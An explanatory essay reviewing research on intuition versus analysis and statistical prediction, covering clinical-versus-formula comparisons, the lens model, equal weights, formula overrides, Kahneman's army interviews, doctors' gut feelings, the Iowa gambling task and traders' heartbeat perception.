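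This is good evidence that people can combine several cues quickly without going through them one by one. But they need to see the cues together and know roughly how much weight to give each one. A fire commander who sees the smoke, feels the heat and hears the fire all at once may be able to combine them quickly. A doctor who has to open a patient's test results, letters and drug chart on separate screens is closer to a student using Mouselab. Both explanations may therefore be right, each for a different way of presenting the same facts.

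People can reach a wrong answer whether they rely on one cue or quickly combine several. The students in Berlin who misjudged the direction of cues about mammals' sleep and road accidents would have gone wrong either way. In most of these laboratory tasks, the researchers supplied the cues' weights or made them easy to work out. Outside the laboratory, people have to learn the weights from experience, and they may have learned them badly.

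### When overload makes analysis worse

Analysis can become less accurate as information increases and still be more accurate than intuition. Suppose a buyer who analyses the facts about each flat finds the best one 80% of the time when she has five facts per flat, and 60% of the time when she has 40. If her first impression is right 50% of the time in both cases, she should still analyse, even with 40 facts. To find out when intuition is the better choice, researchers have to measure the accuracy of both kinds of judgement at each amount of information.

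Oskamp, Slovic, and Tsai and colleagues measured how one kind of judgement, probably a mixture of intuition and deliberation, changed as the cues increased. Payne and colleagues compared explicit methods with one another. Mikels and colleagues came closer to comparing intuition with deliberation, since they compared feelings with analysis, but their participants had to work from memory.

People with too much information can analyse a smaller part of it instead of relying on intuition. Slovic's handicappers chose in advance the five of 88 variables they most wanted, and on average they predicted as well with those five as with 40. A handicapper overwhelmed by the full chart could have gone back to his five variables and studied them carefully.

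## Comparisons of expert judgement with statistical formulas

A handicapper who studies only his five favourite variables can combine them in his head or use a formula that gives each one a weight and adds them up. Psychologists have compared these two methods in well over a hundred studies, mostly on predictions about people, such as which patients will attempt suicide or which students will do well at university.

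### Two reviews

The argument began with Meehl's 1954 review, in which formulas nearly always beat clinicians. According to Kahneman and Klein, the predicted outcomes ranged from academic success to recidivism and violence, and the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had. In 1965 Meehl counted a single study in which clinicians had done better. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, notes that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg soon disputed even that one.

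William Grove and colleagues published a much larger review in 2000, covering 136 studies, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and experts in eight, with little or no difference in the other 65. They estimated that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Some of the widest gaps were in predicting college grades, suicide attempts, job turnover and the length of stays in psychiatric hospitals.

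Experts therefore did as well as or better than the formulas in 73 of the 136 studies. But a tie is a good result for a formula, because using one costs far less than an expert's time. Grove and colleagues included only predictions about people, so experts who predict other things, such as horse races and the weather, may have a different record.

### Unaided judgement, quick or careful

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, define expert judgement in these comparisons as human judgement based on "informal contemplation" and sometimes on discussion, for instance at a case conference. This definition covers both a psychiatrist's snap judgement and a committee's long deliberation.

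We therefore can't tell from most of these studies whether the experts would have done better by thinking for more or less time. To find out, researchers have to compare quick experts with careful ones, as Norman and colleagues did with Canadian doctors. A formula's designer may deliberate for months about which cues to include, but anyone can then use it in seconds without thinking about the case.

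### A judge against a model of the same judge

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, isolated the value of applying the same calculation every time by using formulas that came from the experts themselves. He reanalysed judgements that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists, who had rated 861 patients from least to most psychotic based on their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. Every patient already had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis.

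For each psychologist, Goldberg used regression to find the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He then used the weights to produce new ratings, and checked whether these or the psychologist's own ratings agreed better with the diagnoses. He did not use the diagnoses to fit the weights, so the models could not have contained any information about psychosis that the psychologists didn't have. The table shows correlations with the diagnoses.

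| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Formula that adds three of the scores and subtracts two | 0.44 |

The model was more accurate than the psychologist it was modelled on in 86% of the pairs. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate 72% of the time.

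A model can beat the person it copies because people judge the same case differently on different days. Goldberg attributes this to boredom, fatigue, illness and other distractions. The model applies the psychologist's usual weights every time. Averaging the judgements of all 29 psychologists worked even better than modelling a typical one, since their random errors largely cancelled out. However, rating 861 profiles is tedious, so a psychologist who sees six patients a day may be more consistent than these were.

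### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed a framework, the lens model, that shows how much inconsistency costs. Both the judgement and the outcome depend on the same cues, and the judge sees the outcome through them, as if through a lens. In its simplest form, the model breaks accuracy into three parts:

accuracy = knowledge × predictability × consistency

Knowledge measures how closely the judge's weighting of the cues agrees with the best weighting. Predictability measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome. Consistency measures how closely a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the judge's answers. Each is a correlation with a maximum of 1.

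Suppose a judge's knowledge is 0.9, her consistency is 0.6, and the predictability of the outcome is 0.7. Her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.38. A formula that applied her weights identically in every case would have a consistency of 1 and an accuracy of 0.63. If she instead learned the perfect weights but applied them as inconsistently as before, her accuracy would be only 0.42.

The full equation has a second term, for anything the judge knows that a weighted sum leaves out. She may know, for example, that a high score on one scale matters only when another score is low. With G for knowledge, R for predictability, S for consistency and C for this additional knowledge, it reads:

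accuracy = G × R × S + C × √(1 − R²) × √(1 − S²)

For a typical psychologist in Goldberg's study, the first term is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or 0.24, and the second adds about 0.05. Replacing the psychologist with a model raises the first term to 0.31 but removes the second. The model therefore gained 0.07 from consistency and lost 0.05 because it left out things the psychologist knew, which explains why it often outperformed the psychologist by a small margin.

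The equation's consistency score measures how well a weighted sum reproduces a judge's answers, so someone who faithfully followed a complicated rule would score low even if she always gave the same answer to the same case. Kahneman and Klein nevertheless think random variation is the only plausible explanation of Goldberg's result. The averaged ratings support their view, because averaging removes random variation and it raised the consistency score from 0.77 to 0.89.

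*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens-model results for 259 tasks from 78 papers. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and models of the judges would have averaged 0.64. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the 0.64 from the lens-model equation and did not test the models on new cases, so it may be somewhat too high.

Their results also bear on information overload. Judges' average knowledge score was 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more. Consistency did not depend on the number of cues. So people with many cues seem to have had more trouble finding the right weights than applying their own weights consistently. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and nobody had randomly assigned judges to few or many cues.

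The gap between judges and their models was smaller when the judges were experienced, and also when they had to find the cues themselves instead of receiving them from the experimenter as a list of numbers. Judges who had to look for cues apparently noticed things that the researchers had not recorded. Most laboratory tasks gave judges no chance to do this, so the models had an advantage that they might not have in a hospital ward.

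### Equal weights

If models of judges succeed because they capture the judges' good sense about weights, random weights should do much worse. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this in 1974. For each of several tasks they generated 10,000 sets of random weights, keeping only the direction of each cue, so that higher test scores always counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. Dawes reports the average correlation with the real outcome:

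| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

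Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better, so the judges' weights can't explain why the models beat them. It was enough to know whether each cue raised or lowered the prediction and to add the cues up without mistakes. Equal weighting, which is like tallying but uses each cue's exact value, beat even regression in the three student tasks, where there were few past cases to estimate the weights from. Dawes suggests that regression needs 15 to 20 past cases per cue to do better than equal weights.

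Precise weights matter less than most people expect. For example, if two cues are unrelated, a score that counts the first double and a score that counts the second double still have a correlation of 0.80.

Equal weighting requires putting the cues on a common scale. Dawes describes two applicants to graduate school, one with 750 on the admissions test and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. If the raw numbers were added, grades would make almost no difference. If the standard deviation among applicants is 50 for test scores and 0.3 for grades, the first applicant is 1.4 standard deviations ahead on the test and 1.3 behind on grades. She therefore ranks slightly higher, which few people could work out by looking at the two files.

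The last row of the table probably understates the judges' skill. The judges were the University of Oregon's admissions committee, and Dawes could use the committee's ratings for only 23 of the 111 students. The university had admitted all 111, so the comparison leaves out the applicants the committee turned down and doesn't measure how good it was at spotting hopeless ones.

Bank loan officers provide a harder test, because they predict bankruptcies for a living. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 of them used five financial ratios to judge which 30 of 60 companies had gone bankrupt within three years. Unusually, the officers did slightly better than models of their judgements, classifying 74% of the companies correctly against the models' 72%. Goldberg then reanalysed the data after adjusting some very skewed ratios, and 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on. The ratio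 of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the companies correctly, and only nine of the 43 officers did better. However, someone choosing one ratio in advance might have picked a worse one.

Dawes's best-known example predicts a couple's happiness by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, describes the first test, in which 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. He warns researchers to ask about happiness before couples start counting, because one woman decided to file for divorce after doing the calculation. In a later sample of 27 people in Oregon, the correlation with happiness was a more modest 0.40.

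### Facts outside the formula

Meehl himself described the most famous exception. Suppose a formula based on age, academic field and introversion gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. His doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now disregard the formula. It leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data, but a person who hears about one knows at once that the professor will probably stay home.

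A formula can also fail when conditions change. A lender's formula may fit borrowers from ten prosperous years and fail when a local factory closes. A loan officer who reads the newspaper can see the problem before the first borrower defaults. Kahneman and Klein list several conditions for building a good formula, including a sound list of cues, an outcome that someone can measure reliably, and many similar past cases. The fire lieutenant with a woman hanging from a road sign had none of these, so there was no formula to compare with his intuition.

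Even when a person is needed to perceive the cues, a formula may be better at combining them. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They scored separate features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long patients survived. But a regression formula that combined the doctors' scores for the separate features did predict survival, which suggests that they had seen the relevant signs but combined them badly.

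Dawes concludes from such results that experts are much better at choosing and recording information than at integrating it. A formula can do the integrating instead. For example, a neonatal nurse could rate the "look of the baby" from 1 to 5, and a formula could combine her rating with the infant's temperature and heart rate.

Kahneman and Klein add that the studies have not found clinicians missing strong, obvious cues. They expect formulas to have the largest advantage when every cue is weak, because people struggle to detect the patterns and use them consistently. They expect the same when the cues are nearly perfect, as for the automatic trains at airports, because people's attention occasionally lapses.

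### Overriding a formula

Broken-leg cases suggest a compromise in which the expert sees the formula's answer and overrides it when she knows better. This works only if she overrides rarely. Suppose a formula gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right, and the expert knows a decisive fact in two of the 20 cases it gets wrong. If she overrides only those two, 82 predictions are right. Now suppose she also overrides 20 others because she has a strong feeling about them, and the formula is wrong in eight of these. Her feelings contain some information, since eight in 20 is about twice the formula's usual error rate. But she corrects eight predictions and spoils 12, which leaves 78 right, two fewer than the formula gets alone.

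Overrides of computer forecasts in real companies show a similar pattern. Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies whose planners could adjust a computer's figures. In three of the companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Planners probably made many of the large changes because they knew something specific, such as a coming promotion, and many of the small ones because they felt they should do something. They also wrongly raised forecasts more often than they wrongly lowered them, which suggests optimism.

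Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 companies that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation ended up with workers who left sooner. These managers may have cared about something other than how long workers stayed, but an employer who wants to reduce turnover should probably let them override the test less often.

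Experts also give up on formulas that make obvious errors. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Michigan stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis for this reason. It is a bad reason, because a formula can make errors that any clinician would spot and still make fewer in total than clinicians do. The clinicians' own mistakes are less conspicuous because each one seemed reasonable to the person who made it.

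People still need to supervise algorithms, because someone has to notice when conditions have changed. Kahneman and Klein agree, but cite evidence that people become passive and less watchful once an algorithm is in use. A supervisor who has approved a long run of correct answers is therefore less likely to notice a wrong one.

### The army interviews

Kahneman encountered these problems in the 1950s as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where one of his duties was to assess candidates for officer training. *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) describes one of the tests. Eight soldiers who didn't know one another had to get themselves and a long log over a six-foot wall without letting the log touch the wall or the ground. Kahneman and a colleague watched who took charge, who gave up and who lost his temper. After several such tests, they discussed each man and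 graded his potential as a leader.

Kahneman and his colleague felt sure of the grades they gave officer candidates. But every few months the officer school told them how earlier candidates had turned out, and their forecasts were only slightly better than guesses. The next day they would watch another group at the wall and feel just as sure as before. This experience led Kahneman to coin the term "illusion of validity", by analogy with visual illusions, which persist even when people know about them. He and his colleague had talked over every candidate, so careful discussion evidently did not protect them from the illusion.

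In 1955, when he was 21, the army also asked him to redesign the interview it used to assign all new recruits. RealClearBooks' *Interviewer for the War Machine* (2011) describes the old version as an informal 15-minute chat, after which the interviewer made a decision. When the army compared those decisions with the recruits' performance some months later, it found that the interview had failed miserably.

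Kahneman's replacement procedure had interviewers ask detailed questions about six traits, one at a time, and rate each before going on to the next. UBS's *Daniel Kahneman* gives punctuality and masculine pride as examples. The interviewers were not supposed to worry about their general impression of the recruit. They hated the procedure, and in *Deciding, Fast and Slow*, an interview with the Alliance for Decision Education, Kahneman recalls one of them complaining, "You are turning us into robots." He offered a compromise in which they would complete the six ratings his way, then close their eyes and judge how good a soldier the recruit would be.

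The new interview predicted performance much better than the old one. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman says the interviews went from useless to moderately useful. He was surprised that the rating interviewers made with their eyes closed predicted performance as well as the sum of the six trait ratings. He reports these results in words, without correlations. UBS quotes him as concluding that "intuition is okay, but you don't want to have it too early."

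His explanation is reasonable, because an interviewer who likes a recruit in the first minute may spend the other 14 confirming it. But the army changed the questions, the ratings and the timing at once, so any of these could have produced the improvement. The final rating may also have done well because it mostly repeated the six ratings the interviewer had just written down. A test of delay alone would use the same questions in every interview and randomly assign half the interviewers to give an overall rating at the start.

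The interviewers' intuitive ratings predicted as well as a simple sum, unlike the judgements of the Hodgkin's doctors. Kahneman's compromise also carried almost no risk, because the army could keep both the sum and the final rating and check later which predicted better.

### Models that find their own cues

In the older comparisons, a person chose the cues and turned them into numbers. Newer models can learn which features matter from many past cases, and language models can read a written case history directly. These models can therefore do some of the work that Dawes thought experts did best.

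Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from a medical journal into exercises in which the diagnostician had to ask for each finding and order each test. A system built around OpenAI's language model o3 diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, while experienced British and American doctors averaged 20% on the cases they tried. The doctors were generalists and could not consult colleagues, books or the internet, so they were working well below their usual ability. Even so, the gap is far larger than the few points separating Goldberg's psychologists from their models.

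Access to such a model does not necessarily help doctors. In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases and let half of them use GPT-4, an earlier language model. Those with access scored 76% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access would have gained far more by adopting its answers.

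Newer models have since outperformed both of these, so they now usually beat a doctor's unaided judgement on written cases by a wide margin. However, the doctors could not see or touch a patient in either experiment, and a nurse who notices a change in a baby's colour is using a cue that nobody has written down yet.

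## Gut feelings recorded in advance and checked against outcomes

A nurse can write down that she is worried about a baby even if she can't say what has changed in its colour. If she does so before anyone knows whether the baby is ill, researchers can later count how often she was right, which they could not do from the interviews with neonatal nurses. A record made in advance includes the worries that came to nothing, and nobody can revise it once the test results arrive.

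Recording a gut feeling before the outcome is known removes hindsight but leaves other problems. A worried doctor orders more tests, so she may find illnesses that would have gone unnoticed in a patient she felt easy about, which makes her feelings look more accurate than they are. She may also start treatment early and prevent the deterioration that would have proved her right, which makes them look less accurate. Serious outcomes are also rare, so a study of thousands of patients may contain only a handful. And if a study includes only patients already referred to a specialist, it leaves out most of those whom doctors felt sure were well.

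### Children who seemed well

The best-known study of this kind, *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012), analysed 3,890 children in Flanders, Belgium, who saw a general practitioner or community paediatrician in 2004 with an acute illness. At the end of each consultation, before any news from tests or the hospital, the doctor recorded two judgements. The "clinical impression" was whether the illness seemed serious, based on the child's history, appearance and examination. The "gut feeling" was an intuitive sense that something was wrong, even if the doctor was unsure why. A panel that did not know these judgements later decided which children had needed at least 24 hours in hospital with a serious infection.

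There were 21 such children, and 12 of them had pneumonia. The table also gives separate figures for the 3,369 children whose illness had not seemed serious to the doctor.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| All children, gut feeling | 13 | 107 |
| All children, no gut feeling | 8 | 3,762 |
| Illness seemed minor, gut feeling | 2 | 44 |
| Illness seemed minor, no gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 |

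Among all the children, doctors had the feeling about 62% of those who were seriously ill (the sensitivity) and did not have it about 97.2% of the others (the specificity). Among children who had seemed to have a minor illness, sensitivity was 33% and specificity 98.7%. This smaller group is the better test of intuition, because the examinations had given the doctors no clear reason to worry.

The likelihood ratio combines the two figures:

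likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The likelihood ratio for the children who seemed to have a minor illness is 2/6 divided by 44/3,363, or 25.5. Doctors were therefore about 25 times as likely to have the gut feeling about a child with a serious infection as about one without, a ratio that few single symptoms match.

Bayes' rule shows how much the feeling should change a doctor's mind:

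odds after the feeling = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds of a serious infection were 6 to 3,363, or about 1 to 560, before the gut feeling was taken into account. Multiplying them by the feeling's likelihood ratio of 25.5 gives odds of 1 to 22, a probability of just over 4%. Serious infections were so rare that about 44 of the 46 children who prompted the feeling didn't have one, even though the feeling greatly raised the estimated probability. If one child in ten had been seriously ill, the same likelihood ratio would have turned odds of 1 to 9 into nearly 3 to 1, and the feeling would have been right about 74% of the time.

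Whether 22 false alarms for each real one are too many depends on what the doctor does next. Sending every child who prompts the feeling to hospital by ambulance would be a poor use of hospitals, but a second look takes little time. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague and clear instructions to the parents about what to watch for. Doctors in the study did not always act on the feeling. They had it in four of the nine cases where they did not refer a seriously ill child at the first visit.

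The small number of serious infections makes all these figures uncertain. The likelihood ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82, and the ratio would have halved if the doctor had had no gut feeling about one of the two children in the third row of the table. Doctors also referred more of the children they had a feeling about, so hospital tests may have found more infections in that group. The researchers reply that the ratio was similar among children whose illness had seemed minor, whom doctors did not refer at first.

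The gut feeling was more specific than the clinical impression, but this may be because doctors had the feeling about only 120 children, compared with 294 whose illness they judged serious. People who raise the alarm less often usually raise fewer false alarms, whether or not their judgement is better. The study therefore doesn't show that intuition beat the doctors' reasoned assessment, but it does show that the feeling can add something to an assessment the doctor has already made.

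### What set off the feeling

Among children whose illness had seemed minor, a parent's concern that this illness was different from earlier ones was one of the strongest cues, multiplying the odds of a gut feeling by 36. A history of convulsions had an even larger estimated effect, but very few children had one, so the estimate is extremely uncertain. Doctors were also more likely to have a gut feeling about children who were drowsy, did not laugh, breathed unusually or had lost weight.

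Parents can compare how a child behaves today with how the child behaved on hundreds of other days, so their concern is a sensible cue. But the researchers had told the doctors that a gut feeling might come from noticing an unusually anxious mother, which may have encouraged some doctors to record a parent's worry as their own gut feeling.

The doctors may also have based some of their gut feelings on misread cues. They were less likely to have a gut feeling when a patient had diarrhoea, although it can be an early sign of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A high temperature made no difference once the researchers had allowed for the other cues. Together, the recorded cues accounted for only about a third of the variation in gut feelings, so much of what prompted them remains unknown.

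Later studies of children have been less encouraging. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* covered 8,394 children with coughs, assessed by 518 clinicians in England. Clinicians who felt that something was wrong were more likely to prescribe antibiotics or refer the child to hospital. But once the researchers allowed for other factors, the feeling did not predict which children would come back with a worse illness. Perhaps it added no information beyond the symptoms and signs the clinicians had already recorded, or perhaps it was right and the extra treatment worked.

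*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* studied children with fever in hospital. A feeling that a child was seriously ill had limited value, especially when it came from doctors still in specialist training, but a feeling that the illness would pass predicted the absence of a serious bacterial infection. A likelihood ratio from family practice may therefore not apply in a hospital, where the children and the doctors' information are different.

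### General practitioners and cancer

Cancer is a harder case because its early symptoms are often ordinary and diagnosis may take months. *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) pooled four studies in which general practitioners had recorded whether they had a gut feeling or suspicion. The table shows how many patients turned out to have cancer.

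| Patients | With a gut feeling | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, general practice | 8 of 256 (3%) | 22 of 4,262 (0.5%) |
| Six European countries, abdominal symptoms | 64 of 1,097 (6%) | 65 of 5,167 (1%) |
| Norway, general practice | 58 of 1,515 (4%) | 24 of 3,854 (0.6%) |
| Denmark, already referred for possible cancer | 69 of 287 (24%) | 138 of 982 (14%) |

On average, the odds of cancer were 4.2 times as high when the doctor had a gut feeling, though most of these feelings were false alarms. The study in the last row included only patients whose doctors had already thought them worth investigating. As a result, the chance of cancer was 14% even when the doctor had no gut feeling, and the feeling added less. Excluding that study raises the average to 5.4 times.

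Extra testing may have widened the gap in the other rows. In Norway, doctors investigated 89.5% of patients when they suspected cancer and 30.6% when they did not. Some of the patients they did not investigate may have had cancers that were still undiagnosed when the study ended.

A Dutch study by Donker and colleagues reported a much higher success rate, with cancer following 35% of cancer-related gut feelings. But a success rate depends on how strong a feeling has to be before a doctor records it. *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value* (Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues, 2022) describes a Spanish study that used a questionnaire after every consultation, which picks up weak feelings too. The 155 doctors had a "sense of alarm" about 22% of their 1,487 patients and a "sense of reassurance" about 75%.

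Two months later, 64 of the 1,385 patients whom the researchers could follow had a new diagnosis of cancer or another serious disease. Doctors had felt alarm about 59% of these patients and no alarm about 79% of the others, which gives alarm a likelihood ratio of only 2.8. Of the patients who had alarmed their doctors, 12% turned out to be seriously ill, compared with about one in 40 of those who had reassured them. Alarm still helped predict serious disease after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, type and length of visit, and a list of symptoms associated with cancer, so the doctors were also responding to something beyond these factors.

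These feelings may have been only partly intuitive. Doctors felt alarm more often in consultations longer than six minutes, and those who said they enjoyed analytical thinking felt it more often too. A doctor may become alarmed because she has worked through the symptoms and found that they don't fit together. As in Flanders, the doctors recorded their feelings at the end of the consultation, so we can't tell from the results whether first impressions were better than considered ones.

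Interviews tend to make gut feelings look more reliable because, as with the fire officers' stories, hunches that came to nothing are easier to forget. Friedemann Smith and colleagues cite general practitioners who remembered making a referral on a gut feeling and having a specialist reject it, only for the patient to turn out to have cancer.

### Concern alongside warning scores

Some prediction rules include a clinician's gut feeling. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule for family doctors that checks for four warning signs: a gut feeling that something is wrong, breathlessness, a temperature above 39.5°C, and diarrhoea in a child aged 12 to 30 months. A child with none of these is very unlikely to have a serious infection. The rule has a sensitivity of 97%, compared with 62% for gut feeling alone in Flanders, but a lower specificity, at 87%. It counts diarrhoea in toddlers as a warning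 sign, whereas the Flemish doctors had intuitively treated diarrhoea as reassuring.

Hospital studies have compared nurses' worry with early-warning scores, which add up points for abnormal pulse, blood pressure and other vital signs. Gooske Douw and colleagues (2016) found that Dutch nurses' worry about surgical patients predicted deterioration slightly less well than such a score. Adding the nurses' worry and the signs they associated with it improved the score's predictions.

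Sarah Rossetti and colleagues (2025) built a model that detects nurses' concern from their records, for instance when a nurse checks a patient's vital signs more often than usual. They tested it in a randomised trial on 74 hospital units with more than 60,000 patient stays. The risk of death was about 36% lower on units where staff could see the model's warnings. This is strong evidence that hospitals can save lives by paying attention to nurses' concern. The benefit came from a model that used what the nurses had noticed, so the trial doesn't show that nurses predict better than a model.

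### The Iowa gambling task

Damasio, a neurologist, proposed an explanation of how gut feelings might help people decide. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, experience links certain options to emotional reactions in the body, or to the brain's representation of those reactions. When the person considers a similar option again, the reaction returns as a warning or an encouragement, sometimes without her noticing. He and Bechara tested the idea with a card game in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, explain how it works:

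1. The player receives $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards, and tries to win as much as possible. The game ends after 100 cards, but she doesn't know this.
2. Every card from decks A and B pays $100, and every card from decks C and D pays $50.
3. Some cards also carry a loss. Over ten cards, the losses add up to $1,250 in A or B and $250 in C or D. Ten cards from A or B therefore cost her $250 overall, while ten from C or D earn her $250.
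4. Sensors measure how well her skin conducts electricity, which rises when she sweats, in the five seconds before each choice.
5. After 20 cards, and then after every ten, the researchers ask what she knows about the game and how she feels about it.

Healthy players began to prefer the good decks, and to sweat more when about to make a risky choice, before they could say which decks were good. On average, they reported a hunch at about the 50th card and could explain the game at about the 80th. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in emotion, did not sweat more before risky choices. They kept choosing from the bad decks, some even after working out which decks were bad.

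Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the open-ended questions had missed much of what players knew. They gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire, in which players rated each deck, estimated its wins and losses, and named the deck they would choose if they had to stick with one. The original questions produced much the same results as before. With the questionnaire, most players could identify a good deck when first asked, after 20 cards. They also identified the good decks more reliably than they chose them.

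Maia and McClelland counted a deck as good if it had paid the player well so far, because the bad decks look better at the start. One bad deck pays $100 nine times in a row and then takes away $1,250. After those nine cards, a player is $900 ahead and has good reason to like the deck, so a gut feeling based on her experience would lead her to keep choosing it and take the loss.

Given these results, the experiment no longer provides good evidence that feelings guided players before they knew anything. But the results don't prove that conscious knowledge guided the players' choices. Maia and McClelland acknowledge that players might have worked out their answers only when asked.

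The meaning of the sweating is also uncertain. The bad decks had the more variable payoffs, so players may have sweated because a lot was at stake. When Tomb and colleagues rearranged the cards to make the good decks more variable, players sweated more before choosing from the good ones. Damasio and Bechara suggested that this time the sweating reflected a positive feeling. If so, a player can't tell from sweating alone whether to take the card or avoid it.

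Bechara and colleagues reply that their hypothesis is about emotion, not about whether people are aware of it, and that the main evidence comes from patients who know the right choice but fail to make it. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah suggested that these patients may instead have trouble giving up an early favourite. When they reshuffled the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at first, such patients did about as well as healthy people. Bechara and colleagues answer that giving up a favourite also requires an emotional signal. They concede, though, that these signals can mislead, since patients without normal emotional reactions decide better than healthy people on some tasks.

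### Heartbeats on a trading floor

If bodily signals improve decisions, people who sense them accurately should make better ones. Kandasamy, Garfinkel and colleagues (2016), in *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor*, tested this on 18 male traders at a hedge fund who bought and sold futures within seconds, minutes or at most a few hours. Each trader silently counted his heartbeats, without feeling for his pulse, over six periods of 25 to 50 seconds. The researchers compared his count with a recording:

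score = 100 × (1 − difference between the two counts / average of the two counts)

The traders scored 78 on average, compared with 67 for a group of 48 male non-traders of similar age, most of them students. Traders with higher scores had made more money over the previous year and had worked longer in the markets. The scores accounted for 27% of the variation in profit and 34% of the variation in years of experience.

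However, the main profit analysis used only 16 traders, after excluding a manager who had no trading account of his own and a trader whose profits were so large that they distorted the results. A second analysis, which ranked traders by profit and could therefore include the high earner, found a similar relationship. Kandasamy and colleagues suggest that traders who are poor at sensing their bodies are forced out of the markets, since heartbeat scores averaged 69 among the five least experienced traders and 85 among the eight most experienced. But they did not follow anyone over time or test traders who had left. The link with profit might also arise because successful traders have more time to exercise and fitness improves their scores. The researchers consider this explanation credible, though heartbeat scores still predicted profit after they allowed for heart rate and body mass.

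Another weakness is that people can do well on the counting test without feeling their hearts. Suppose a trader's heart beats 72 times a minute, or 60 times in 50 seconds. If he feels nothing and counts the seconds instead, he reports 50 beats and scores 82, better than the average trader. Olivier Desmedt and colleagues (2018) found that people reported far fewer heartbeats when told to count only those they actually felt. The traders also took a second test, in which they judged whether a series of tones matched their heartbeats. Their results were unrelated to their counting scores, their profits or their years of experience.

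No one recorded the traders' feelings about particular trades either. To test whether gut feelings helped them, researchers would need to ask the traders how they felt about each trade beforehand and compare their answers with the profit or loss.

### Investors who back a few big winners

Angel investors put their own money into very young companies, often before there is a finished product or a known market. They face extreme uncertainty, and many say they rely on gut feel. In *Managing the Unknowable*, Huang and Pearce (2015) examined how these investors decide and how well their judgements predict success.

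Their summary for LSE Business Review describes what investors told them. The investors typically put $10,000 to $20,000 into each company, expected to lose money on most of them, and hoped for a few enormous successes. They considered both the business plan and their feeling about the entrepreneur, but when the two conflicted, they usually followed the feeling. These accounts are evidence of how investors make decisions, or at least how they say they do, but not of whether the decisions are good.

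To test accuracy, Huang and Pearce showed a separate group of investors videos from three American pitch competitions and asked whether they would invest. Four years later, the researchers checked which companies had been great successes, meaning they had been bought by another firm, had sold shares to the public, or had returned ten times the original investment. The investors' feelings about the entrepreneurs predicted these successes.

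Recording the judgements four years in advance makes this much better evidence than the investors' own stories. The standard of success is less convincing, because a larger firm may buy a struggling company cheaply and leave its early investors with a loss. An entrepreneur who impresses investors on video may also attract funding, which could help the company succeed. In either case, the gut feeling could predict the outcome without being a sound judgement of the business.

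In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Huang adds that gut feel helped investors only with the "home runs", not with telling which companies would make money. An invented example shows why that might be enough. Two investors each put $10,000 into 20 companies. The first gets $15,000 back from each of 12 companies and nothing from the rest, so she loses $20,000 despite being right 60% of the time. The second is right only 5% of the time, but makes $300,000 because her one successful company returns $500,000.

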